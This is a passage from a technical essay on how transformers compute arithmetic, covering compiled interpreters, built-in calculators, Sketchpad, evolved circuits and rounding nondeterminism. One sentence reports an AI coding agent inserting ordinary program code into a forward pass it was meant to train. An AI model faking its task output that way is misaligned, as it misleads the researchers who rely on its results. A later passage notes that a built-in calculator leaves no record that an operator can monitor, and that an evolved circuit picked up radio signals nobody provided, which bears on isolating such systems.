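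Chain of thought gets around the limit by adding forward passes. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the gain depends on how many tokens the model can write. If that number grows in proportion to the input's length, the model can imitate any machine with a fixed number of states, which is enough to track the five objects. If it grows as a power of that length, the model can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows as a power of that length. Looping works similarly but without text, by feeding the network's output activations back in as input and running the same layers again.

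The extra steps can require a lot of computation. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that reasoning models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation.

### Why training misses multiplication

Training may not find suitable weights even when a proof shows that they exist. *Augmenting Language Models with Composable Differentiable Libraries* (2024) points to ample evidence that training often fails to find even programs within TC0.

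The clearest case is a pair of small transformers that Bai, Pres and colleagues trained to multiply four-digit numbers (*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, 2025). Each had two layers of four attention heads. They trained the first in the standard way, on 80,800 questions with their answers, and it got about 1% of products right. A 12-layer network did no better.

The second network had the same architecture but was trained by *implicit chain of thought*. Its early training examples included the written working, and the researchers removed a few tokens of it at a time until only the question and answer remained. The network got 100% of the test products right without writing any working. A two-layer network can therefore do this task, but standard training failed to find the weights for it.

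To see where it got stuck, take 12 × 34. The units column contains one product, 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column contains two, 1 × 4 and 2 × 3, which add up to 10, so the digit is 0 and 1 carries. The hundreds column contains 1 × 3, plus the carry, which makes 4. The answer is 408. In general, if *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ are the digits counted from the right, starting at zero, the total for column *k* is

*ĉ*ₖ = (sum of all *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k*) + (carry from column *k* − 1).

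The last digit of *ĉ*ₖ goes into the answer and the rest carries to the next position. With four-digit numbers, the units digit depends on one single-digit product, but the thousands digit depends on ten. The standard model quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits between the hundreds digit and the highest one. Training kept adjusting the model to reduce the error on those four digits, but the error stopped falling.

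The successful model's first layer learned to combine pairs of digits and store their products at various earlier positions in the text. When the model produces a digit of the answer, attention in the second layer collects the products needed for that digit. Bai and colleagues used this finding to improve standard training. They added a penalty for failing to represent the running total *ĉ*ₖ at each digit, and the two-layer model then reached 99% accuracy without seeing any written working. They acknowledge that this penalty is specific to multiplication.

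Bai and colleagues blame the distance between the digits that the model has to combine. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the distance comes from writing the numbers in a line. Wei put two binary numbers on a grid in which each cell holds the product of one digit from each. Long multiplication then needs only a rule that acts on neighbouring cells, moving the products diagonally into their columns and passing the carries along. A network with 321 weights learned this rule from numbers of up to six binary digits. When applied repeatedly, the network got every test product right, including those of 4,096-digit binary numbers.

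That result is impressive, but the grid makes the task much easier. Someone has to fill in all the single-digit products before the network starts, and a fixed rounding step corrects the output after each repetition. Transformers on the same grid also learned the individual step perfectly, but failed completely when they had to repeat it on grids larger than those they had trained on. Extra repetitions don't fix this by themselves. The research laboratory MERL built transformers that could choose how many additional steps to use on each token, and its *ANIRA* reports that they still failed on input sizes they hadn't seen, even though they did the additional computation.

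### A computer written into the weights

A designer who already knows the procedure can calculate the weights instead of searching for them. Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) did this for an entire computer in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*.

The machine has one instruction, called SUBLEQ, which takes three numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. It subtracts the contents of memory cell *a* from cell *b*. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to instruction *c*, and otherwise it continues with the next one. This instruction is enough to write any program. To add 36 to 59, for example, a program can subtract 36 from a cell that holds 0, which leaves −36, and then subtract −36 from 59, which leaves 95.

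dimitrisp, in *Can You Train a Computer?*, a blog post by one of Giannou's co-authors, explains how the transformer carries out an instruction. The input contains the program, the memory and a counter that marks the current instruction. Attention in the first layer fetches the instruction, and the second layer fetches the contents of cells *a* and *b*. Later layers subtract, write the result back and update the counter. The design needs nine layers, and each forward pass executes one instruction. The output becomes the next input until the program stops.

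*Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) proves that a looped 23-layer network without attention can also work as a programmable computer. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) presents a more practical design, which has 22 kinds of instruction in eight layers and runs programs written in the programming language C. Its memory has a fixed size, so each step takes the same amount of computation however long the program has been running.

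Training can produce such a computer. After dimitrisp's research group had tried and failed to do this, he gave the problem to two AI coding agents. Both failed at first, and one of them put ordinary program code for the difficult parts into the forward pass. With guidance from dimitrisp, the other eventually trained a standard transformer with 4.9 million weights to run SUBLEQ on 32 memory cells, each holding a number from −128 to 127. Although the network was trained only on single steps, it ran complete programs, including multiplication and square roots, correctly in more than 99.5% of about 800 runs. Its longest correct run took 61 steps.

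Most of the network's mistakes were copying errors. It always gave the correct values for the cells that were supposed to change, but it occasionally altered one of the 30 or so that it only had to carry over. The network had to learn to copy through attention, even though the chip it ran on copies numbers perfectly.

This is one informal experiment on a very small machine, and another was less successful. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) describes a transformer that learned to fetch two numbers from memory but not to add them reliably while also handling the other instructions. When the same project calculated the weights instead of training them, 964 weights were enough to match a conventional interpreter on every test program.

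### Percepta's WebAssembly machine

Percepta, an applied-AI company, announced the best-known compiled computer on 11 March 2026; the attempt described on austegard.com was meant to reproduce it. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer whose weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set into which programmers can translate C and other languages. The transformer receives a program as tokens and writes out the result of every instruction until the program ends.

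For 3 + 5, the program puts 3 on a stack (a pile of stored numbers), puts 5 on top, adds the two and outputs the result. The transformer does the sum itself, without an outside program. It writes 3, then 5, then 8, and each entry also records how the height of the stack changed.

A normal computer overwrites its memory, but a transformer can only add tokens to the end of its text. To read a memory cell, Percepta's machine therefore uses attention to find the last value written there, among possibly millions of earlier entries. Ordinary attention compares the current position with every earlier one, so each step gets slower as the text grows.

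Percepta's solution is to give each attention head only two numbers per position to compare. austegard.com's version of the formula stores an entry for cell *j* under the pair (2*j*, −*j*²). To look up cell *i*, the head uses the pair (*i*, 1), multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. The score is

2*ij* − *j*² = *i*² − (*i* − *j*)²,

which is highest when *j* equals *i*. In a search for cell 4, cells 3 and 5 both score 15 and cell 4 scores 16. The head then takes the value with the highest score and ignores the rest, whereas ordinary attention would blend them.

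The stored pairs are points on a curve, and the search finds the point that lies furthest in a given direction. Geometric methods can do this without checking every point. The number of checks grows with the logarithm of the number of points, so searching a million points takes about 20 checks.

Attention also computes running totals. In the 3 + 5 example, the stack's height changes by +1, +1 and −1. A head that attends equally to all three changes computes their average, one third, and multiplying by three gives the current height, 1. The machine computes its position in the program the same way.

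As a demonstration, Percepta compiled a conventional Sudoku solver and ran it inside the transformer. It solved a famously hard puzzle by Arto Inkala in under three minutes, and the company reports 100% accuracy on hard Sudokus. A correct solver on a correct interpreter should be that accurate, but the demonstration also shows that the machine can run for millions of steps without an error.

### How much slower it is

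Percepta reports more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor, and each instruction takes at most five tokens, so the transformer executes roughly 6,000 to 30,000 instructions a second. The post gives no speed for the same programs running directly on the processor. Assuming two billion cycles a second and one simple instruction per cycle, the processor would be about 70,000 to 330,000 times as fast, and would take less than three milliseconds to do the work that took the transformer three minutes. The gap may be larger, because modern processors often complete several instructions per cycle.

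Most of the slowdown comes from the size of the network. The code in the post defines seven layers with about 64,000 weights, not counting the tables that convert tokens to activations and back. At two operations per weight, the chip performs about 130,000 operations to produce each token. That is very little computation for a transformer, but a lot for carrying out part of one instruction.

Leeney (2026), in *Computers and Computation*, objects that anyone who wants to run WebAssembly can run it directly. The weights are compiled rather than learned, so the machine offers no evidence that a trained language model could do the same. Percepta anticipated the objection, arguing that its method leaves every step visible and would allow training to adjust a network through the computation. Leeney points out that taking only the highest score blocks the usual method of training, and that nobody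 has shown that a smoother version would work.

I think the objection is right about the machine's usefulness as a calculator. The demonstration is still good evidence about what weights can represent. Earlier theory had established this only for much less practical designs. But a network with 64,000 weights can't hold a conversation or work out which program to run for a given question. Percepta suggests pairing it with a general language model, but the post doesn't demonstrate such a pair. Percepta has also released code for compiling programs into transformer weights.

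### Calculators wired to activations

Percepta's machine still rebuilds addition out of operations on activations. Another approach uses the activations to choose the numbers, then adds them with the chip's own arithmetic.

The design in *Augmenting Language Models with Composable Differentiable Libraries* lies between the two. It attaches a small simulated computer and a library of compiled programs to the last layer of Llama 3.2. The language model's activations choose a program and supply its inputs. The simulated computer can multiply by looking up the answer in a table. To find 2 × 4, it represents each number as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that number's position. Multiplying the table by the first list picks out the row for 2, and multiplying that row by the second list picks out the 8. These steps allow ordinary training to adjust the connections, but the design worked best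 for shallow programs that do most of their work in parallel.

*OccamLLM* (Dugan, Jimenez Benetó and colleagues, 2024) made the calculator a separate component. It left Llama 3 unchanged and trained a small add-on that reads the model's activations and chooses an operation. A symbolic module then applies the operation to numbers from the text, and a switch selects the next output from either this module or the language model. The system scored 100% on single operations, including division, logarithms and sines.

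The Integrated Gated Calculator goes further, because the activations supply the numbers as well as the operation. Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, inserted it after an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B and trained only its 17 million weights. For the question "What is 324 times 87332?", it works like this:

1. When the user's message ends, an attention step searches the activations for the digits and the operator. It produces a probability for each possible digit in each place.
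2. The module takes the most probable digits and assembles them into two whole numbers.
3. The graphics chip calculates with these numbers in its own integer format, and the module selects the result for the right operator, 28295568.
4. A second trained part feeds the digits of the result into the activations for the answer. Adjustable gates control how strongly it does so, and can shut it off when the question involves no arithmetic.

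Ordinary training can't pass through the third step, because a small change to a weight either leaves the digit the same or switches it to another. Dietz and Klakow therefore gave the reading part its own training signal, the correct digits and operator for each example.

The system got 99% right on BigBench Arithmetic, a set of problems with numbers of up to five digits. It scored 98% on division and 99% on each of the other operations. The same Llama model with a conventionally trained added component of equal size got 70% overall and only 22% on multiplication. The calculation is exact, so the remaining errors presumably come from misreading the numbers or miswriting the answer.

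The main limit is the length of the numbers. The version Dietz and Klakow tested handles up to ten digits, and a designer has to set the maximum before training. It also performs only one calculation per question, and they tried it only on simple, predictable phrasings. They left word problems, where the model has to work out which numbers to use, for later research.

Dietz and Klakow say that building the computation into the network is faster than calling a calculator through text, partly because nothing has to move between the graphics chip and the main processor. Avoiding that transfer seems to save little time, and the larger saving comes from not having to write out the request. Leeney timed a text-based calculator running on either chip and found that a calculation took 20 to 160 microseconds, compared with about 23 milliseconds for the model to produce one token.

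### Sketchpad

*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) gets exact arithmetic from a small model without using a calculator. The model is Qwen3.5-0.8B, which can read images as well as text, with about 10 million extra weights added and trained. An ordinary program, the runtime, lays the problem out in columns on a sheet and shows the model a picture of three cells at a time. In a sum, these are the two digits in a column and the incoming carry. The model outputs the digit to write, the carry and the next operation. The runtime writes these on the sheet and moves to the next column.

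The model receives no other input, so the number of possible pictures is limited. For addition, each of the two digits can be 0 to 9 or blank, and there may be a carry, which makes 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 possibilities. Multiplication, subtraction and division bring the total to 2,446. The model got 12 of these right before its extra training and all of them afterwards.

Mohsenvand proved, in the proof-checking language Lean, that a model with no errors on these pictures makes no errors on a problem of any length. Each correct step leaves the sheet in the correct state for the next step, so the next picture is also one of those already tested. The guarantee also allows for slightly different rounding on the chip. The correct output always scored at least 3.02 higher than the next best, so changing every score by less than half that amount can't affect the answer. The margin was smallest for 5 +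 6 without an incoming carry.

The proof depends on restricting what the model sees. In a chain of thought, each step can also attend to all the earlier steps, whose number keeps growing. Mohsenvand constructs models that pass every test in any finite set and then fail on a longer problem, because the influence of the earlier steps eventually outweighs the correct rule. Chain of thought may still work on long sums, but no finite set of tests can guarantee that it will.

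Mohsenvand then compared Sketchpad with ten other models on 220 problems, consisting of sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of up to 20-digit numbers. The other models could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Correct out of 220 |
|---|---|
| Sketchpad | 220 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 207 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 121 |
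| Qwen3.5-0.8B, without Sketchpad | 23 |

The leading models are very good at long arithmetic when they can write their working. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon made mistakes only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Sketchpad's lead over the best of them is only three problems. The guarantee is a more important advantage, because GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers looked just like its right ones.

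The guarantee covers the model's steps but not the runtime, the program that determines where to look and arranges longer procedures such as division. The runtime does a large share of the work, and a mistake in it could still produce a wrong answer. Sketchpad is also slow, taking about a tenth of a second per step on a laptop. In a separate test, sums and differences of up to 20 digits took a median of two seconds.

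Turning a question into a calculation is also unreliable. Mohsenvand trained a second version of the model to hold a conversation and call the sheet when it needs an exact result. This version wrote the correct calculation for 92.8% of new word problems. On a held-back standard set of school problems, it scored 5.8 percentage points lower than the original model. It did worse even without the sheet, so the extra training seems to have damaged its reasoning.

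### Whether the ability belongs to the model

Sketchpad's model has learned to add single digits, and an outside program extends this to long numbers. The Integrated Gated Calculator is a harder case, because its trained parts haven't learned to add. They find the numbers, and the chip adds them.

Percepta compares a language model that uses tools to a person in an aeroplane. Humans can't fly, and building a machine that flies for them doesn't change that. Percepta was writing about calculators called through text, but the comparison applies just as well to a calculator inside the network. Dietz and Klakow suggest replacing their calculator with a database lookup, which would give the model a different ability, although the trained parts around the module would be doing much the same job as before.

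A transformer can look back at earlier text even though engineers designed the attention mechanism that lets it do so. Likewise, the fact that engineers put the calculator in the network isn't enough to show that the model can't use the chip's arithmetic. The calculator also lets the activations determine which numbers the chip computes with and returns the result in a form the network can use, which doesn't happen in an ordinary forward pass.

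It is reasonable to say that the combined network can multiply 324 by 87332 and that the original Llama model can't do so reliably. The distinction matters because someone who copies Llama's weights without the module and its code doesn't get the ability. The combined network also has no method that it could extend to longer numbers. The calculator can't take a problem with eleven digits, so the model has to estimate the answer or request a tool.

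A built-in calculator is also harder to supervise from outside than a tool. A tool call appears in the text, where the serving software can record or refuse it. The Integrated Gated Calculator leaves no request in the text, so an operator has to read the numbers inside the module to know what it calculated. Those numbers are explicit digits, unlike the numbers in a sum that the network does by itself.

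## When rounding and physics affect what a network does

Engineers deliberately connected the calculators described in the previous section to the network. But a chip also has properties that nobody meant a network to use, such as rounding, small circuit delays and stray electrical effects. In a few small experiments, automatic searches have produced systems that depend on these properties. These experiments are the strongest evidence that a learned system can exploit its hardware without anyone building a connection for it.

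### A linear network that isn't quite linear

A neural network normally alternates two kinds of step. A linear step multiplies the activations by weights and adds up the results. A nonlinear step then changes those results in a way that multiplication and addition can't, for example by replacing every negative number with zero. Without nonlinear steps, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, just as multiplying by 3 and then by 2 is the same as multiplying by 6.

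OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) showed that this is true only in theory. The network in the post used float32, a floating-point format with one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. The smallest number above zero that float32 stores in the normal way is 2^−126, or about 10^−38, which the post calls *min*. The gap between zero and *min* is about eight million times as wide as the gap between *min* and the next number up. Chips can fill the gap above zero with special numbers called denormals, but software can turn denormals off, and the TensorFlow library did so for most of its operations. Any result smaller than *min* then becomes zero, which programmers call underflow.

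A tiny network shows what underflow makes possible. It has two inputs, each either 0 or 0.6. Unit A adds the inputs and multiplies the total by *min*. Unit B adds them and multiplies the total by 10 × *min*. The output layer divides A by *min*, divides B by 10 × *min*, and subtracts the first result from the second. On paper the two results always cancel, so the output is always 0. With underflow, the network behaves like this:

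| Inputs | Unit A | Unit B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0 | 0.6 × *min*, which becomes 0 | 6 × *min* | 0.6 |
| 0 and 0.6 | 0.6 × *min*, which becomes 0 | 6 × *min* | 0.6 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 1.2 × *min* | 12 × *min* | 0 |

The output is above zero only when exactly one input is on. This function is called exclusive or, and no truly linear network can compute it.

OpenAI trained a three-layer linear network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images. The code divides the first layer's results by 2^125, so any result between −0.5 and 0.5 underflows, and multiplies the final output by the same number to restore its size. The two training methods gave very different results:

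| Training method | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 94% | 92% |
| Evolution strategies | over 99% | 96.7% |

Evolution strategies reduced the error rate on test images from 8% to 3.3%, and OpenAI attributes the improvement to underflow. The post doesn't report running the same weights with denormals on to see whether accuracy fell, which would be the most direct check. But backpropagation is normally good at training a network this simple, so evolution strategies probably didn't just find better linear weights.

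The network's designers helped it use underflow by removing the usual nonlinear steps and choosing a scale at which underflow would matter. The resulting ability also depends on a software setting, and the same weights would probably make a worse classifier on a system with denormals on.

### Why backpropagation missed the effect

Backpropagation, the usual way to train a network, applies calculus to each operation in the network's formula to work out how a small change to each weight would alter the error. The formula for unit A multiplies the total by *min* and leaves out the rounding, so its slope is the same everywhere. Backpropagation therefore uses the same slope at a total of 0.6, where rounding keeps the real output at zero, as at 1.2, where it doesn't.

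Evolution strategies don't use the formula's slope. They make many copies of the network, change the weights of each copy slightly at random, run the copies and score their outputs. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give an update that amounts to

new weights = *w* + *α* × (1/*Nσ*) × (sum of *fᵢεᵢ* over all copies),

where *w* is the current weights, *εᵢ* is the random change to copy *i*, *σ* scales those changes, *fᵢ* is the copy's score, *N* is the number of copies and *α* is the step size. The weights move towards the changes that scored well. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017) compares the method to simple hill-climbing.

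Suppose the total in unit A is 0.9 × *min*, so its output is 0. Raising the total by 0.2 × *min* makes the output 1.1 × *min*, and lowering it by the same amount leaves the output at 0. The measured slope between those two points is 1.1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.75, whereas the formula's slope is 1. The measured slope includes the jump at *min*, so evolution strategies can move the weights to put that jump where it improves the score.

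### A circuit evolved on a real chip

A search that scores real outputs can also select for physical effects. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that a computer evolved directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of simple logic cells that a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the grid, configured by 1,800 bits.

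The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but the circuit had no clock or other timing components, and many people thought the task was impossible. Each cell passed on a signal in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasted 0.1 milliseconds, tens of thousands of times as long.

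The search began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second tones and measured the average output voltage for each frequency. The greater the difference between the two averages, the higher the score. For the next generation, the computer kept the best string unchanged and made 49 new ones by combining high-scoring strings and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each. None of the original circuits could do the task at all. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit did it without visible error, and Thompson stopped the search at 5,000, after two to three weeks.

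To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed the outputs of as many as possible without affecting the circuit's behaviour, which left 32 cells. A few of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse, in one case much worse. Thompson suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. The cells also weren't working as ordinary logic gates. During the search, the output often took voltages and waveforms that digital designers try to prevent.

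The final circuit worked perfectly over the 10°C range the chip had been exposed to during the search. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones briefly pulsed to the wrong voltage, because the circuit's timing depended on delays and other properties that change with temperature.

Thompson also loaded the final population of circuits into a different corner of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its score, but another came within 0.1% of perfect. After 100 more generations, the population again included a perfect circuit. Thompson planned to evolve later circuits on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. Only effects common to all those conditions would then improve the score.

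### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a similar search. Layzell connected ten transistors to a board of programmable switches and tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal at that frequency. The board had no capacitors, which designers normally use to set the timing. Oscillation was very unlikely to arise by chance, so the score also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise.

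Half of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They had apparently amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, with the metal tracks on the circuit board serving as an aerial. The test sampled the output for only two milliseconds, and the signals were steady enough to pass it. The search had built a sensor that nobody had provided or asked for, which is relevant to how completely such a system can be isolated.

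The true oscillators also depended on their surroundings:

- Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%.
- Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again once the computer had reloaded them, but only if it set the switches in the original order.
- In earlier experiments, some circuits needed the oscilloscope that measured them, because current flowed to ground through it.

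These circuits transferred poorly because the search tested them in only one laboratory, with one set of parts. A circuit that relied on the soldering iron scored as well as one that didn't, so the search did not favor the more general design.

A language model has much less opportunity to do this. In these experiments, changing the string of bits rewired the hardware, whereas a model's weights are only data. Digital circuits are also designed to treat a range of voltages as the same 0 or 1, so small changes in temperature or supply voltage normally don't affect the numbers a model computes, although rounding does.

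### How rounding changes a model's answers

Language models often use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 7 bits for the fraction. PyTorch's *Precision tutorial* gives the example of 1.00390625, which float32 can hold exactly. bfloat16 can't, because the next number it can hold after 1 is 1.0078125.

With so few digits, the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, 1230 + 4 is 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the other 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports 102 different totals from adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders.

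This is why a model can answer the same question differently even when the serving software always picks the highest-scoring token. The answer can change because the number of requests that the software processes together, known as the batch size, varies. When a batch is small, the software may split each long sum between several cores to keep them busy, which changes the order of addition. Other people's requests can therefore affect an answer, but only through how many there are. Thinking Machines, an AI company, shows that a common explanation, that the chip's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, is usually wrong for a forward pass, because repeating exactly the same calculation gives exactly the same result.

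Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City. When Thinking Machines replaced the software's routines with ones that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, the new routines took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

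The effect can be larger in models that write a long chain of thought, because one different token early on can lead to a different line of reasoning. *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that, for a 7-billion-weight reasoning model running in bfloat16, changing only the batch size, the number of chips or the type of chip altered benchmark accuracy by up to 9% and response length by up to 9,000 tokens.

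### What low precision does to arithmetic

Rounding can also limit which calculations a network can do. A bfloat16 number has eight significant bits, so counting by ones in bfloat16 works only up to 256. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256. In float32, counting by ones works up to about 16.8 million.

In *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this limit for transformers that have a fixed number of layers and answer without writing out intermediate steps. They compared networks that use a fixed number of bits for each number with networks where that number of bits grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. The table shows how wide a network needs to be in each case, where *n* is the number of digits.

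| Task | Fixed number of bits | Bits grow with the logarithm of the length |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | at most proportional to *n*² | constant |
| Adding many numbers | faster than any power of the input size | constant |
| Multiplying two numbers | faster than any power of the input size | at most proportional to *n*² |

The proof relies on a problem called Majority, which asks whether more than half of a list of bits are 1s. A network that can add many numbers can solve Majority by adding up the bits. But a network with a fixed number of layers, a fixed number of bits per value, and a width that grows only as a power of the input size is no more powerful than a fixed-depth circuit of simple logic gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that such circuits can't solve Majority at any reasonable size. The network therefore can't add many numbers either, and the same goes for multiplication.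 With more bits, a single neuron can hold a running total.

Feng and colleagues treat float32 as the growing case and formats such as int4, which has only 4 bits, as the fixed case. This is a judgement about practical lengths, because every real format has a fixed number of bits. The theorem doesn't give the length at which a particular format will fail.

To fill part of this gap, Feng and colleagues trained small transformers in float32 and bfloat16. Both kinds were over 94% accurate when adding two numbers of up to 32 digits. On sums of three binary numbers, the float32 networks stayed nearly perfect, while the accuracy of the bfloat16 networks fell steeply between 7 and 10 digits. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B in bfloat16 and in a compressed int4 version. Compression reduced its accuracy on sums of three longer numbers by nearly 20%. Compressing a model to save memory may therefore make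 it worse at arithmetic.

### Three faults at Anthropic

Hardware and serving software can also accidentally reduce the quality of a model's answers. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the problem to three overlapping faults, none of which involved a change to the weights.

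One was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change to how the software spread requests across servers then made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. If a user's request went to the wrong server, their next message was likely to go there too.

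Another fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in the middle of English answers.

The remaining fault did involve rounding. The model computed the probabilities of possible next tokens in bfloat16, but the TPUs work most naturally in float32, so the compiler, the program that prepares code for the chip, converted some steps to float32. Different steps could then produce different results for which token was the most probable, and the software sometimes discarded that token. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. When engineers removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, they exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. For some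 batch sizes, this method gave completely wrong results. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and moved more of the calculation to float32. Its usual tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. In Turing's terms, the faults were errors of functioning, although software caused them rather than a broken chip. Similar complaints can have other causes. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a later decline to changes in Anthropic's products and found that the software running the model was unaffected.

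### Being affected is not the same as making use

A model uses a hardware property only if training has shaped its weights so that the property helps it do its task. We can test this by removing the property. Thompson's circuit got worse when its unconnected cells could no longer vary, so it was using them. The Qwen3 model lost speed when Thinking Machines removed the effect of batch size, but nothing suggests it lost any ability. Claude's answers improved when Anthropic fixed the faults.

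The experiments suggest three conditions for learned use:

1. **The property changes the system's outputs.** If it has no effect on them, training has nothing to work with. Small temperature changes fail this condition in a language model, because the digital circuits absorb them.
2. **The training signal reflects that change.** Underflow changed the outputs of OpenAI's network under both training methods, but only evolution strategies took account of it. The signal also has to register small improvements. Thompson's earlier attempts failed when the score recorded only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold.
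3. **The property is stable.** It has to stay the same for long enough during training to be worth relying on, and it has to be there when the system is in use. The radio signals were stable for the length of the test, which was enough for a good score but not for a useful oscillator.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because the property must also offer something the system can't get more easily another way. OpenAI's network needed underflow because it had no other nonlinear step. A language model already has nonlinear steps in every layer, so it would gain little from one that works only on numbers near 10^−38.

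### Whether reinforcement learning meets the conditions

Developers train most current models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training software makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. The scores come from real outputs, which include the effects of rounding, so this looks more like Thompson's method than ordinary training does.

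But the scores only determine which tokens to encourage. The training software still uses backpropagation, which ignores the rounding, to work out how to change the weights. If a rounding effect happens to produce a correct answer, the update makes that answer more likely through the ordinary formula, but doesn't specifically strengthen the rounding effect. Evolution strategies would strengthen it, because they change the weights at random and keep whatever works on the real chip.

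Training by backpropagation can still make a network tolerant of rounding. It uses the rounded activations that the chip computed, so it can adjust the weights to reduce the errors that rounding causes. A tolerant network should work at least as well with exact arithmetic, though, so it isn't using the rounding.

Training can also become unstable, because the software that generates the answers often rounds differently from the software that updates the weights. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, this mismatch made the model's reward collapse partway through training unless the researchers corrected for it. *Defeating the trainer generator precision mismatch in TRL* describes a run that trained a model only to write the shortest possible answer. The model should have learned to stop immediately within a few steps, but the run failed to converge.

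Thinking Machines solved the problem by making the two programs produce identical numbers, and training then went smoothly without a correction. Rounding that is the same every time is a stable property of the network, so it meets the third condition, although backpropagation would still not meet the second.

Evolution strategies could meet all three, and they are no longer limited to small networks. Sarkar and colleagues made them about a hundred times faster for models with billions of weights, and matched a common form of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. They also trained a language model from scratch using only integers, mostly 8-bit, with up to 1,048,576 altered copies per update. The model's rounding affects its outputs, which training scores directly. Integer addition is also stable, because the total is the same in any order unless it is too large for the format.

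That model predicted new text slightly better than a float32 transformer trained by backpropagation, needing 3.40 bits per byte compared with 3.58. But the two models also differed in design and training method, so we can't tell from this comparison whether rounding helped the integer model. Its designers also chose the integer format deliberately, and the model didn't learn to use a quirk they had overlooked.

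There appears to be no published case of a large language model learning to use a rounding or physical effect in its chips. Few researchers seem to have looked, although a first test would be fairly simple. Researchers could run the same weights at higher precision and on several types of chip, then check whether the model consistently loses a particular ability whenever one effect is missing. If the model were only sensitive to rounding in the ordinary way, some answers would get better and others worse.

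## What a model can look up: weights, context and stored files

The 2016 forum post that doubted whether a digital mind would be good at arithmetic also questioned the assumption that it would have perfect recall. That assumption comes from the way computer memory works. Every storage position has a number, called its address, and a program that supplies the address gets back exactly what it last wrote there.

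A language model can draw on three stores of information: its weights, its context and, if the serving software allows it, files and databases. All three are held in ordinary computer memory or on disk, and the serving software can read any of them exactly. The model has to retrieve information in other ways, which differ for each store.

### How much fits in the weights

A model can name the capital of Mongolia without outside help because training has adjusted its weights so that the question leads to the right answer. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured how much knowledge a network can hold in this way. The researchers invented as many as 20 million people, each with a random birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer, and trained models on short biographies of them. Because these details were random, a model couldn't work them out and had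 to store them.

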